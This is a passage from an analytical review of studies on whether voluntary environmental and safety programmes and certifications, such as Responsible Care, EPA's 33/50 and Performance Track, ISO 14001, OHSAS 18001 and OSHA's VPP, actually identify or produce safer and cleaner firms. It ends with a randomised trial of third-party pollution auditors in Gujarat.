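The instrument, a firm's share of hazardous air pollutants, is also questionable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that firms with a higher share were more likely to join. Li and colleagues expected the opposite, because firms already paying to meet the legal requirement would not want the extra cost of a voluntary programme. In a 2017 appendix to their later work, Li and colleagues re-estimated the accident model on newer data. For 1995 to 2004, firms with a higher share were less likely to join, as they had expected, but this result was also significant only at the 10% level. For 2005 to 2010, the share barely predicted membership. The estimated effect of membership changed from more accidents in the first period to fewer in the second, and neither estimate was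 significant at the 5% level.

The matched estimate is therefore a better guide to the size of any reduction. It is also more useful for forecasting, because it compares plants that would look alike to a well-informed outsider. It suggests that a member's plant was somewhat less likely to have a serious accident than a similar plant outside the programme, whether or not the programme was the reason. But the rates in the table imply only about 126 accidents at members' plants in 14 years, a small number for estimating a difference.

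Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that an accident causes $26 million in property damage on average. If membership did cause the smaller reduction in accidents, it saved about $180 million a year across members' plants.

### Why might a programme prevent accidents but not pollution?

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast by the costs and benefits of each improvement to the firm. A company with fewer accidents can save on insurance and legal claims. Managers can often reduce accidents by paying more attention to safety, and workers have good reason to cooperate. The programme encouraged this by making chief executives sign the annual reports and answer to other chief executives at regional meetings. Reducing toxic releases, by contrast, often requires new equipment or a redesigned process. Some of the chemicals were also unregulated, so a firm might gain nothing by releasing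 less of them.

If this explanation is right, a voluntary programme works best when it pushes firms towards something that already benefits them. It would be less useful against harms that fall mainly on other people, the ones regulators most need to prevent.

But part of the contrast may come from how the outcomes are recorded. A more diligent member might report more pollution without polluting more, whereas any firm would find it hard to overlook a death or three hospital admissions.

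The contrast matters to other industries that want to copy the programme. The US commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that oil and gas drillers adopt self-regulation modelled on Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran note that nobody had yet shown that such a programme reduced accidents. They regard self-regulation as a complement to government rules.

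### Did outside auditors make a difference?

King and Lenox concluded that a programme like Responsible Care might need penalties from well-informed outsiders. They pointed to the nuclear power industry, where a government regulator backed the industry's own programme. By the late 1990s, some chemical industry leaders were also publicly calling Responsible Care's results disappointing. The association announced an overhaul in 2002.

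*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that government rules covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002. A claim to exceed the rules can therefore lose its meaning even if the firm's conduct never changes, because a firm that kept exactly its original promises would have gone well beyond the law at first but would mostly have been obeying it by 2002.

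From 2005, members had to have outside auditors certify their management systems, and all first audits were due by the end of 2007. Members must renew their certificates every three years. The auditors check that a company has a system for setting and meeting goals and can show progress, but the standard sets no limit on emissions.

To test whether the new rule changed members' conduct, two studies compared how members and other firms changed after 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), the published version of the 2013 draft, found no discernible average effect on emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

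These null results do not show that certification had no effect, because serious accidents are so rare that a study could easily miss a large change. The 2014 draft by Li and colleagues included only 150 accidents in 16 years, about 55 of them at members' plants. In their 2017 appendix, they estimated from about 20,000 plant-years that certification led to 0.09 more accidents per 100 plants a year. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from 0.46 fewer accidents to 0.64 more. Members' plants averaged 0.81 accidents per 100 a year in the 2014 draft, so certification could have cut accidents by more than half, or raised them by more than three-quarters, without the study detecting it.

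When Li and colleagues used instrumental variables to correct for firms' reasons for joining, the interval widened to between 18 fewer and 27 more accidents per 100 plants, so joining could have substantially reduced accidents, substantially increased them or had little effect. Results for single years can also mislead. Members' plants had no accidents in 2009, but they also had none in 2004, the year before the certification requirement took effect.

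The emissions study is probably more informative, because plants report their releases every year and researchers do not have to wait for rare events. The 2013 draft found that emissions fell throughout the period at both members' and non-members' plants. Members' plants remained dirtier, and certification did not change how fast they improved.

Both studies looked for a change in how members behaved, but certification might instead have changed which firms were members. If the prospect of an audit drove careless firms out of the association, membership would have become a better sign of a careful firm, even if no plant had changed how it operated. Neither study shows whether this happened. The 2014 draft could not have detected it, because it excluded the post-2001 data for firms that were members in 2001 but no longer members in 2005.

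### What the industry gained

The programme may have benefited its members even if it did little to improve their conduct. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, examined how an accident at one chemical firm affected the share prices of others. They tracked 735 firms over the five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 in which someone was hurt or killed, excluding Bhopal.

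Before Bhopal, an average accident cut the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The loss was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible after the programme began. It shrank because accidents at member firms did less damage to other firms' share prices. Non-members benefited as much as members did.

Barnett and King suspect that better communication was responsible. Members gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and the industry coordinated its response when something went wrong. If they are right, the programme could have protected the industry's reputation without making its plants cleaner or safer. But we can't tell from share prices whether investors were merely reassured or correctly believed that members had become safer.

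*Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018) reports that OSHA gave members fewer, and possibly more lenient, planned inspections, meaning those not triggered by a plant's recent performance. The difference was too small to lower members' overall chance of being inspected, which also depends on accidents and complaints. Still, OSHA seems to have treated membership as a sign of safety. The matched comparison of accident rates gives some support for that view, but the unadjusted rates suggest the opposite. Lighter inspection also makes violation counts a poor way to judge members.

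The industry responded to its critics mainly by changing the programme. Barnett and King write that the programme's leadership changed, partly because of articles suggesting that it had not reduced pollution, and that the association reportedly began to discipline lax members. The association said the outside audits would make the programme more credible, and it requires members to publish environmental data on its website. Some critics have questioned the industry's motives from the start. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Irresponsible Care*, a report on chemical accidents from 1990 to 2003, describes the programme as an attempt to deflect criticism of the industry's record.

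Members can truthfully report large reductions in emissions, but those figures alone cannot settle this dispute because emissions have fallen at non-members too. A fair comparison requires knowing which firms belonged and when. Li and colleagues repeatedly asked the association by phone and email for its membership records for 2002 to 2004, the years just before certification began, but it refused to provide them.

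## Did members of government environmental programmes outperform other firms?

The chemical industry wrote Responsible Care's rules and let members grade themselves. Two EPA programmes offer limited evidence that membership means more when a government agency runs the programme. Members of 33/50 cut their toxic releases faster than other firms by most measures, but researchers disagree about whether the programme was the reason. The EPA promoted members of Performance Track, its flagship scheme, as the country's best performers, but never had the evidence to show that they were.

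### Why researchers disagree about 33/50

The EPA invited 10,167 firms to join 33/50, and 1,294 accepted. Between 1990 and 1996, members' releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 59.3% and other firms' by 42.9%. Those totals overstate the programme's effect, because an international treaty already required the phase-out of two of the chemicals, which damage the ozone layer. Non-members also cut the 17 chemicals much faster than industry cut its other toxic releases, which fell by 25.3%. The programme may have influenced firms that never joined, or firms may have had other reasons to stop using these chemicals.

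Among the manufacturers Innes and Sam studied, firms that later joined the programme cut their releases by 18.5% from 1988 to 1990, while firms that declined cut theirs by 35.5%. This contradicts some critics' suspicion that firms joined because they had already made most of the promised cuts. From 1991 to 1995, the average member cut its releases by 50% and the average non-member by 34%. The programme may have caused the members' larger cuts, or members may have been catching up after putting off their easiest cuts.

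To separate these explanations, Innes and Sam modelled each firm's decision to join and used the result to correct for unrecorded traits that might make members more likely to cut pollution anyway. They estimated that membership cut emissions by more than 45%, adding together the extra reductions in each year from 1992 to 1995. Between 70% and 85% of that total came in 1992, and the further effects in later years were not statistically significant. Even on the most favourable reading, then, joining was associated with one large cut rather than steadily faster improvement.

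The timing also makes it uncertain whether the programme caused the cuts in emissions. A firm that joined in the second half of 1991 and cut its emissions in 1992 may have ordered the new equipment before it signed up. The model also uses earlier enforcement actions against a firm to predict whether it joined, but leaves out any direct effect of those actions on its later emissions. If a penalty in 1990 led a firm to clean up in 1992, the estimate of the programme's effect could wrongly include that improvement.

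In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) compared 126 plants that had made commitments with 1,908 that had not, all belonging to 197 member firms. The EPA counted a company as a member even if only one of its plants took part, and it gave the publicity to the company. A plant that made its own commitment therefore earned no extra public credit, so the comparison tests what a pledge achieves without a reward. Between 1991 and 1995, emissions fell by 46.3% at plants with commitments and 42.8% at the others. After adjusting for each plant's past emissions and other traits, Vidovic and Khanna concluded that the commitments had not contributed to the decline.

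That conclusion is stronger than their results support. In one of their three main models, the committed plants reduced emissions significantly. They count another model as showing no effect, but its estimate is that a commitment cut a plant's emissions by 43%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 75% cut to a 29% increase. An effect as large as the one Innes and Sam found would fall well within that range. Vidovic and Khanna's case is stronger in a larger sample of 8,583 plants, where no model showed a significant reduction and one alternative method gave weak evidence of an increase.

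The two studies also addressed different questions. Innes and Sam compared firms that joined with firms that did not, whereas Vidovic and Khanna mainly compared plants whose owners had all joined. If a chief executive signs the pledge and gets every plant to cut its emissions, but only two of the plants write to the EPA, comparing those two with the rest would not reveal the pledge's effect.

Vidovic and Khanna found that emissions were falling for reasons unconnected with a plant's commitment. One possible reason they suggest is that the government had recently begun to publish each plant's toxic releases, which embarrassed the worst polluters. Another is that regulation of hazardous air pollutants was coming, and a plant preparing for it would have cut many of the 33/50 chemicals too. Any study that does not fully account for these pressures will attribute some of their effects to the programme.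 An earlier study by Khanna and Damon, which according to Innes and Sam did not account for changes over time, still estimated the programme's effect at less than 19%.

Whether members cut their emissions more than non-members depends on which firms one counts. In the EPA's full records, members' combined releases fell by 41.8% from 1991 to 1995 and non-members' by 30.4%. Among the publicly traded companies in Vidovic and Khanna's sample, non-members' releases fell slightly more, by 43.6% against 42.4%. Innes and Sam also studied publicly traded companies, but only manufacturers. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and averaged across firms, so a small firm's percentage cut counted as much as a large one's. In 1991, knowing that a large listed company was a member would have told an outsider little about how much its total releases would fall.

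### Lighter enforcement that nobody had promised

Members of 33/50 seem to have faced lighter enforcement, although the EPA called the programme "enforcement neutral" and said they would get no relief from normal enforcement. Inspections of their plants fell, and Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 membership had reduced a plant's chance of facing an enforcement action by 44%. They adjusted for the plant's earlier emissions and compliance record, and interpret the remaining difference as an unspoken reward.

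Firms seem to have expected friendlier treatment from regulators if they joined. A recent enforcement action raised a firm's estimated chance of joining by 12 percentage points, and the firms with the most to gain from such treatment were generally the most likely to join. Innes and Sam consider this a fair bargain because the government got less pollution in return. But if most of the reduction came in the first year, regulators kept rewarding firms for it long afterwards.

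### What lasted after 1995

The EPA closed 33/50 in 1995, so researchers can check whether members kept up their new habits after the programme ended. McGuire, Hoang and Prakash (2017), in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, followed about 12,000 plants until 2013. They measured which methods of reducing pollution the plants used, not how much the plants emitted.

The EPA ranks these methods. It prefers source reduction, in which a plant avoids creating the waste, for example by replacing a toxic solvent. Next come recycling the chemical, burning it for energy, and finally treating it so that it does less harm. McGuire and colleagues estimate how much a parent firm's membership changed the chance that a plant used each method for the 17 chemicals:

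| Method | 1991–95 | 1996–2004 | 2005–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source reduction | +9 points | −5 points | no significant change |
| Recycling | +13 points | +8 points | +20 points |
| Burning for energy | +10 points | no significant change | no significant change |
| Treatment | +35 points | +31 points | +24 points |

Source reduction, the method the EPA most wanted, increased during the programme and then fell back. Treatment, the method it wanted least, increased the most, and that increase lasted. The EPA had told members that reductions by any method would count towards the goal, so they had little reason to choose source reduction, which was harder.

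McGuire and colleagues attribute the lasting changes to the programme, but members' plants may already have been treating more of their waste. Nobody can check this, because plants did not report these practices before 1991. To correct for firms' reasons for joining, the researchers used the EPA's first invitations, which went to about 600 of the largest emitters. They adjusted for each parent firm's emissions in 1990, but very large polluters may own more treatment equipment for reasons that this adjustment misses.

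The results for other chemicals add to the doubt. Membership apparently raised the use of treatment by 31 points for chemicals that 33/50 did not cover, nearly as much as for those it did. McGuire and colleagues suggest that plants applied what they had learned more widely, but a permanent difference between the two groups of firms would produce the same pattern. McGuire and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Bi and Khanna that found no sign of a continuing effect on emissions in the two years after the programme closed.

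### How the EPA picked its "top performers"

Performance Track, which ran from 2000 to 2009, looked much stricter. The EPA modelled it on the workplace-safety VPP and admitted individual sites, not whole companies. A site needed an environmental management system, a plan for communicating with its neighbours, and a record free of recent criminal convictions and significant civil violations. It also had to show past improvements (normally two) and commit to new ones that went beyond the law (normally four). It had to reapply every three years.

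In return, the EPA publicised its members and gave them low priority for routine inspections. Fifteen states agreed to do the same, a few of them with conditions. Members could also store hazardous waste for longer and file some pollution reports less often. Using the EPA's own estimate, Coglianese and Nash (2014) calculate in *Performance Track's Postmortem* that these privileges saved each site only about $1,350 a year. In a 2006 EPA survey, members ranked regulatory privileges last among twelve possible reasons for joining.

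Coglianese and Nash, whose research the EPA partly funded, studied how the agency chose members for its programme. Staff checked applicants against enforcement databases and reviewed a 29-page application, but they did not visit a site before admitting it. Each site picked its own goals, which had to be "significant", but the EPA did not define the word. When an application fell short, staff often helped the applicant fix it. The EPA accepted 783 of 1,044 applications.

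In 2003 EPA staff visited 24 sites already admitted to the programme and, at 15 of them, found substandard management systems that the paperwork had not shown. Until 2004 the EPA let applicants audit their own systems. It then began to require an independent audit, and these problems became less common. But over the life of the programme, staff made only about 250 visits, fewer than one for every three sites admitted.

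The EPA nevertheless described its members as the nation's top environmental performers. It could not know this, because it collected data on achievements and goals only from applicants and never compared them with similar sites that had not applied. The description hardly made sense for some members, since about half held no major environmental permit and, by the end, 37 of the 547 were post offices.

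### Were the members any cleaner?

The EPA's Office of Inspector General made a rough comparison between Performance Track members and other firms for its 2007 review, *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value*. Coglianese and Nash report that 22 of 27 members had lower toxic releases than their industry average, and 22 of 35 had a better compliance record than average. The EPA took this as confirmation that its members led their peers. The office also concluded that the programme had no clear plans linking its activities to its goals and no measures to show whether it was getting results.

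The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because a few very dirty plants can pull an industry's average far above what most plants release. If five plants release 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 tonnes, the average is 20 tonnes, and four of the five are below it. With releases spread like that, a group of ordinary plants would do about as well as the 27 members did. On compliance, 13 of the 35 members had more problems than the average firm in their industry, even though the programme was meant for leaders. The other 22 beat the average, but if half of all sites do so, chance alone could plausibly produce that many.

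The auditors also found that only 2 of 30 member sites had met every commitment they made in their applications for a three-year period. The EPA replied that many of the commitments were deliberately ambitious and that sites had met more than half overall. That is a reasonable defence of the sites, but outsiders still can't rely on any particular promise. Each site also chose its own targets, so a site that met all of them might have aimed low.

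In the first of two comparisons of their own, Coglianese and Nash found that successful applicants released about three million fewer pounds of toxic chemicals than unsuccessful ones, after adjusting for industry and other traits. This suggests that the screening did some good, although only around 200 sites had usable data. The difference was no longer significant when they weighted the releases by the risk to people nearby.

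For the second, they ranked 129 members against all the US plants that report toxic releases, and 64% of the members fell in the riskier half. This ranking does not adjust for a plant's size or industry, so it does not contradict the auditors' comparison within industries. A large chemical plant can be cleaner than its competitors and still endanger more people than most factories do. But people living next to a member site could not take its Performance Track flag as a sign of low risk.

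Members reported saving 2.87 billion gallons of water and making large cuts in waste and greenhouse gases. The EPA never compared these results with what other sites achieved over the same years, so they don't show whether joining changed what members did. Many commitments concerned water, energy, materials and waste, and sites save money by using or discarding less of these, so some members would surely have made such cuts anyway.

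### What set the members apart

Members were not clearly cleaner than other firms, which leaves open why they joined. Coglianese, Nash and a colleague matched five member sites with five similar sites that had never applied, and interviewed the environmental manager at each. All ten sites had clean compliance records for at least two years, and nine had reduced their toxic releases. Managers in both groups described much the same pressures from customers, neighbours and regulators.

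The differences between member sites and the others were internal. Managers at member sites described environmental excellence as part of the site's identity and liked dealing with regulators and community groups, and their bosses supported voluntary programmes. One manager saw joining as a way to recover from a tainted past. Managers at the other sites cared about obeying the law and avoiding accidents, and saw little point in convincing outsiders of their good intentions. They saw joining as paperwork that took time away from the job.

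Five pairs are too few to generalise from, so Coglianese and Nash also ran a survey, which received 678 usable replies and showed the same pattern. Applicants rated the importance of government recognition at 3.8 on a five-point scale, while other sites rated it at 3.0. Applicants also asked community and environmental groups for their opinions more often, and 75% of applicants belonged to another voluntary environmental programme, compared with 31% of other sites. Coglianese and Nash call such sites extroverts.

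Applicants said they went beyond the law in more areas than other sites did (4.7 out of nine, against 3.4). They also rated their own environmental performance higher, at 4.6 out of five against 4.2. Both groups thought they were well above average, though, and sites that value recognition may describe themselves more generously. Only about a third of the applicants who received the survey replied, as did about a fifth of the other sites.

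Extroversion gives a regulator no reason to inspect a site less, though it might help the site hear about problems sooner. Performance Track drew complaints on this point. An advocacy group reported in 2006 that 14 members appeared to have broken federal environmental laws at least six times in three years. Lisa Jackson called the programme window-dressing shortly before President Obama chose her to run the EPA, and she closed it in 2009.

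### Pooling the evidence

Individual studies disagree, so people can cite one that supports the answer they prefer. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list five that found that voluntary programmes reduced pollution and six that found no benefit or harm. Counting studies ignores their size, and several of the eleven examine the same programme.

A meta-analysis puts the gap between members and non-members in each study on a common scale and averages the gaps, usually giving more weight to larger or more precise studies. Darnall and Sides combined nine studies this way and found that non-members outperformed members by 7.7%, according to Environmental Protection. Flankova and colleagues (2024) pooled 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that programmes with stricter governance did better.

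Both findings can be true, because the first compares members with non-members and the second compares programmes with each other. In a hypothetical review of ten equally weighted studies, members might do 12% worse than non-members in the seven that cover lax programmes and 4% better in the three that cover strict ones. Members would then do about 7% worse on average, even though the strict programmes work as intended. Darnall and Sides's figures are consistent with this, since the gap was widest where firms monitored themselves.

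However, pooling studies cannot correct their flaws. If most of them don't separate the effect of joining a programme from existing differences between firms that join and firms that don't, the average won't either. Members of strict programmes might perform better because the rules change their conduct or because careless firms don't join.

How one judges strictness also matters. Potoski and Prakash placed Performance Track in the most stringent class of programmes because of its entry conditions and continuing requirements. Its written requirements justified that classification, but nobody visited the applicants. WasteWise, with its short online form, clearly required little. Easy entry encourages free riding, in which a firm benefits from a programme's reputation but leaves the work to other members. Performance Track's long application deterred some free riders, but it mostly tested whether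 applicants could describe their sites well.

Agencies also have a reason to keep entry easy. Coglianese and Nash compared membership across dozens of government programmes and found that those offering the largest rewards had the fewest members. Agencies that offer more also demand more, and the extra demands seem to deter firms more than the rewards attract them. Even Performance Track, with its modest demands, attracted fewer than one in a thousand of the roughly 700,000 US sites that need environmental permits. A programme strict enough for membership to be informative would probably leave regulators no better informed about almost every other site.

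## Do management-system certificates identify safer and cleaner firms?

Workplaces with a safety certificate seem to have somewhat fewer accidents than similar workplaces without one, but plants with the environmental certificate ISO 14001 are not reliably cleaner than others. Researchers disagree about whether either kind of certification itself improves conduct. A certificate ought to be better evidence than membership in Performance Track, which admitted sites that nobody from the EPA had visited, because an outside auditor has been to the certified site. Certificates are also much more widespread. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) reports that 1,645 US sites and more than 36,000 worldwide were certified to ISO 14001 by 2001.

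### What the auditor looks for

To earn an ISO 14001 certificate, a plant must review its environmental practices, write a plan for managing them, assign responsibilities, and set out how it will correct problems. It must also train its staff, keep records and audit itself. An outside auditor checks that all this is in place and returns every year. Setting up the system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant.

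None of these requirements limits what the plant may emit. Plants with poor legal records can be certified, and Potoski and Prakash note that they don't have to show better compliance to keep the certificate, because the standard requires only a commitment to improve. Suppose a plant emits 130 tonnes of a pollutant when its permit allows 100. If it has recorded the excess, put a manager in charge of the problem and documented a plan to get back under the limit, an auditor could properly certify it while it was still breaking the law.

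That plant at least has a working system. A worse possibility is decoupling, where the system exists only on paper. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, accept that outside audits reduce this risk, but add that audits cannot guarantee honesty or stop a plant from changing its practices after certification.

### Are certified plants cleaner?

King, Lenox and Terlaak studied 7,899 US manufacturing plants between 1995 and 2001. To find out which plants actually had an environmental management system, they used a part of the Toxics Release Inventory in which plants describe how they have reduced waste and where the ideas came from. They counted a plant as having a system if the ideas came from sources such as an internal audit or a formal employee suggestion scheme.

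Certified plants were more likely to have an environmental management system, so a certificate was some evidence of one. Plants with a system also later improved their environmental performance. Certification itself brought no significant improvement, although few plants had been certified long enough for a reliable test. King and colleagues suggest that many plants had adopted good practices before ISO 14001 existed and later used the certificate to get credit for them.

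Yet the certified plants polluted more than other plants of the same size and industry. Poor performers were more likely to set up a management system, and among the plants that had one, the poorer performers were more likely to have it certified.

Their customers may explain this. Plants were more likely to certify if their potential buyers were far away or abroad, and so less able to see how the plants were run. Suppliers to car makers were also more likely to certify, after Ford, GM and Toyota announced they would favour certified plants. A buyer who already knows a supplier is dirty may want evidence that it is working on the problem, and a certificate can provide that.

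The theory of costly signals also helps explain why poor performers were not deterred. In the earlier example, a bad firm stayed out because it risked exposure and a penalty. But a dirty plant with a genuine management system has made no false claim that could be exposed. It may also gain more from the system than a clean plant would, because it has more waste to eliminate. King and colleagues conclude that the more a standard's practices help weak performers, the less its certificate will distinguish strong ones.

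Michael Toffel reached nearly the opposite result in *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, using data on thousands of US manufacturing plants. In separate tests, he found evidence that cleaner plants were more likely to adopt ISO 14001 and that plants improved after adopting it. He suggests that outside verification may explain why his results differ from those of earlier studies, which examined programmes without it.

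The choice of comparison group may be one reason for such disagreements. Toffel, whose research the EPA funded, found that plants seeking certification performed poorly for their industry but better than their firm's other plants. They also tended to belong to relatively clean industries. A hypothetical certified plant might release 70 tonnes a year, while similar plants in its industry release 50, its firm's other plants 90, and the average manufacturing plant 100. It would be dirtier than its competitors but cleaner than its sister plants and the average factory. Toffel warns that his results varied substantially, in size and statistical significance, with the comparison group and the measure of performance.

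A certificate is at best an unreliable guide for someone comparing two suppliers in the same industry. King and colleagues' result also comes from the standard's first years, and the mix of certified plants may have changed as more plants certified.

Certificates that do set rules for production have not clearly done better at changing conduct. Blackman and Rivera (2010), in *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of "Sustainable" Certification*, looked for studies of certified crops, timber, fish and tourism. They found 37, of which only 14 credibly estimated what would have happened without certification. Six of the 14 found some environmental or social benefit. Blackman and Rivera point out that producers who already meet such a standard have the strongest reason to join, since they can collect the higher price without changing anything. Such a label could therefore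 identify greener farms even if certification did not change how they operate.

### Fewer days out of compliance?

Breaking environmental law is closer to what most people mean by misconduct than pollution is. Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 US plants, 151 of them certified by the end of 2001, and measured the share of 2000 and 2001 that each plant spent out of compliance with air-pollution rules. They estimate that certification cut that share by 7.7 percentage points, which they round to about 25 days a year.

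The actual gap between the two groups was much smaller. Certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and other plants 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. Even this difference may be too large, because Potoski and Prakash also give 11.4% as the average for all the plants, nearly all of which were uncertified. A regulator could have learned almost nothing about a plant's compliance from its certificate alone.

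Both figures could be right if troubled plants were the ones that joined. The estimate implies that without certification, the certified plants would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time. There is some support for this in the plants' histories. Those that had been out of compliance for about half of 1995 and 1996 were more likely to certify than those with perfect records, and so were plants that inspectors visited often. (Plants that were always out of compliance rarely certified.)

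But most of the estimated 25 days comes from the statistical correction for who joined, which rests on a doubtful assumption. Potoski and Prakash used a plant's earlier toxic emissions as the instrument, arguing that these do not directly affect compliance because air rules mostly prescribe equipment and record-keeping, not the amount emitted. Still, a plant with high emissions probably has more equipment to maintain, and so more ways to break the rules. They report that the result does not depend on this instrument, but without it the correction depends entirely on an assumption about how the plants' unrecorded traits are distributed.

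Lighter inspection could also have made the certified plants look better than they were, because the model accounts for inspections in 1995 and 1996 but not for those in 2000 and 2001. Regulators who spoke to Potoski and Prakash thought well of the standard. One called it the "gold standard" of its type but said that very few regulators would give certified plants an automatic pass.

Potoski and Prakash also suggest that certification helped plants with poor records more than those with perfect ones, but the difference they found is well within the margin of error. The estimated benefit fell from 7.7 points to 6.5 when they restricted the sample to plants with perfect records. This result gives little reason to recruit poor performers for certification.

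### Are certified workplaces safer?

OHSAS 18001, the basis for the newer ISO 45001, applies the same approach to workers' health and safety. An auditor checks that the employer has the required processes and procedures, but the employer can pass whatever its injury rate. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification companies' records with US government injury data from 1995 to 2016. Even before certification, workplaces that adopted the standard had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Viswanathan and colleagues then matched them with similar workplaces, compared how both groups changed, and estimated that certification cut injuries and illnesses by a further 20%, and cases in which a worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties by 24%.

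If this is right, the selection effect and the programme effect both favour certified workplaces, and an outsider can trust the certificate as a sign of better-than-average safety. A Danish study supports the selection effect but not the programme effect. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 workplaces that obtained a safety certificate with 12,297 similar ones that did not. The first group already had 14% fewer severe accidents than the second two years before certification, and 15% fewer three years after it. Reportable accidents as a whole did not decrease after certification either.

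A 20% cut like the one in the US study would have moved the Danish workplaces from 14% fewer severe accidents before certification to about 31% fewer. An effect that large looks unlikely, because the 95% confidence interval three years after certification runs from 3% to 25% fewer. It is still possible because the starting figure is also uncertain, and the true gap before certification could have been as small as 2%. Dyreborg and colleagues also point out that the workplaces may have become safer while preparing for the audit, in which case some of the improvement before certification would be due to seeking it.

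The two studies also used different records. The US injury data come from a survey that employers fill in, and certification could lead them to record more or fewer of their injuries. The Danish accident data come from an insurance register, and severe accidents are hard to leave out of any record. The Danish result is therefore stronger evidence on whether certification prevents serious harm, at least in Denmark.

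Certification companies have been less cautious. BSI, which sells these certificates, told clients that the American research could "conclusively prove" the benefits of such a standard. The research reported on roughly 300 certified workplaces, all of which had chosen to certify.

Certified workplaces were safer in both studies, but in Denmark the difference was modest. Certified Danish workplaces had about 85 severe accidents for every 100 in a similar uncertified group. A labour inspectorate that stopped visiting certified workplaces would be ignoring places with most of the usual risk.

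### Do certified firms follow their own procedures?

Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues (2022), in *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*, surveyed 4,202 Danish workplaces to test whether certified firms do more day-to-day safety work than other firms or commonly keep their safety systems only on paper. Certified workplaces reported more effort on safety procedures, as expected, and also more effort on the content of safety work. This counts against the view that certificates are only for show. However, the workplaces were describing themselves, and one that had adopted a system for show would have a strong reason to give the same answers.

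Hohnen and Hasle's *Making work environment auditable*, a case study of certified safety systems in Denmark, found that the systems struggled with complex problems in the work environment even where firms complied with the standard. Certification also changed which topics the firms dealt with and how. A missing machine guard is easy to list on a checklist and for an auditor to confirm, but problems that don't fit on a checklist may get less attention after certification than before.

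### Sites that kept their status after a death

OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs should be a harder test than a certificate. To qualify, a site needs a low injury rate as well as a safety system, and its assessors work for the regulator rather than a company the site has hired. By 2009 the programme covered more than 2,200 worksites and 800,000 workers, according to the trade magazine EHS Today.

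When a worker dies at a member site, OSHA's regional staff are supposed to review the site's safety system and decide whether it should remain in the programme. For the 30 member sites that had deaths between January 2003 and August 2008, GAO found no record in the programme's files of any action by the staff who ran it. In OSHA's separate inspection files, GAO found that some of these sites had violations related to the deaths, including one site with seven serious violations. Some sites that no longer met the programme's definition of exemplary had remained in the programme.

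These 30 sites show that membership could be out of date, even after an event as serious as a death. An outsider who saw a site on the list knew that it had once satisfied OSHA, but could not assume that it still did. The sites do not show that members were more dangerous than other workplaces, because they were a small share of the membership and GAO did not compare them with similar sites outside the programme.

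Five years earlier, in 2004, GAO had reported more favourably that OSHA's voluntary programmes appeared to have had many positive outcomes. According to EHS Today, it relied partly on visits to nine worksites, where employers and employees described fewer injuries and better relations with OSHA. Members are likely to speak well of a programme that honours them. The less favourable evidence came from comparing two sets of OSHA's own files, which the agency could have done itself.

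GAO recommended that OSHA document what its staff do after a death or serious injury, check that its regions follow the rules, and set measurable goals for the programme. In August 2009 OSHA's acting head, Jordan Barab, responded with a memo, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*, ordering regional offices to make changes.

### When the plant pays the auditor

OSHA's staff had little to gain by overlooking a bad site, beyond saving themselves work. A private auditor usually has a stronger motive to overlook problems, because the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who fails too many clients will lose them to a more lenient competitor. ISO 14001 audits and most financial audits work this way.

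The best evidence of how much this matters comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, India (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The trial studied audits that the state requires of highly polluting plants. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends the results to the regulator.

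Auditors had to renew their licences every two years and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any who filed false reports. Despite these rules, many auditors were evidently not taking all the required samples. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but taking those samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees.

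The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
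- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants that had stayed under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% over the limit. Pollution varies from day to day, so the two readings at any one plant could easily differ, but chance would not put so many of the auditors' readings just under the limit.

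Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings under the old system were false passes. The new system reduced this by 80%. Its effect on what a pass was worth is easiest to see with 100 readings of each kind:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 85 | 67 |
| Readings within the limit when engineers checked | 56 | 62 |
| Largest possible share of reported passes that were true | 66% | 92% |

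Under the old system, a reading had a 56% chance of being within the limit without an audit report to go on. A reported pass could raise that to 66% at most, so the audit added very little information. Under the new system, a pass was strong evidence that the reading was within the limit.

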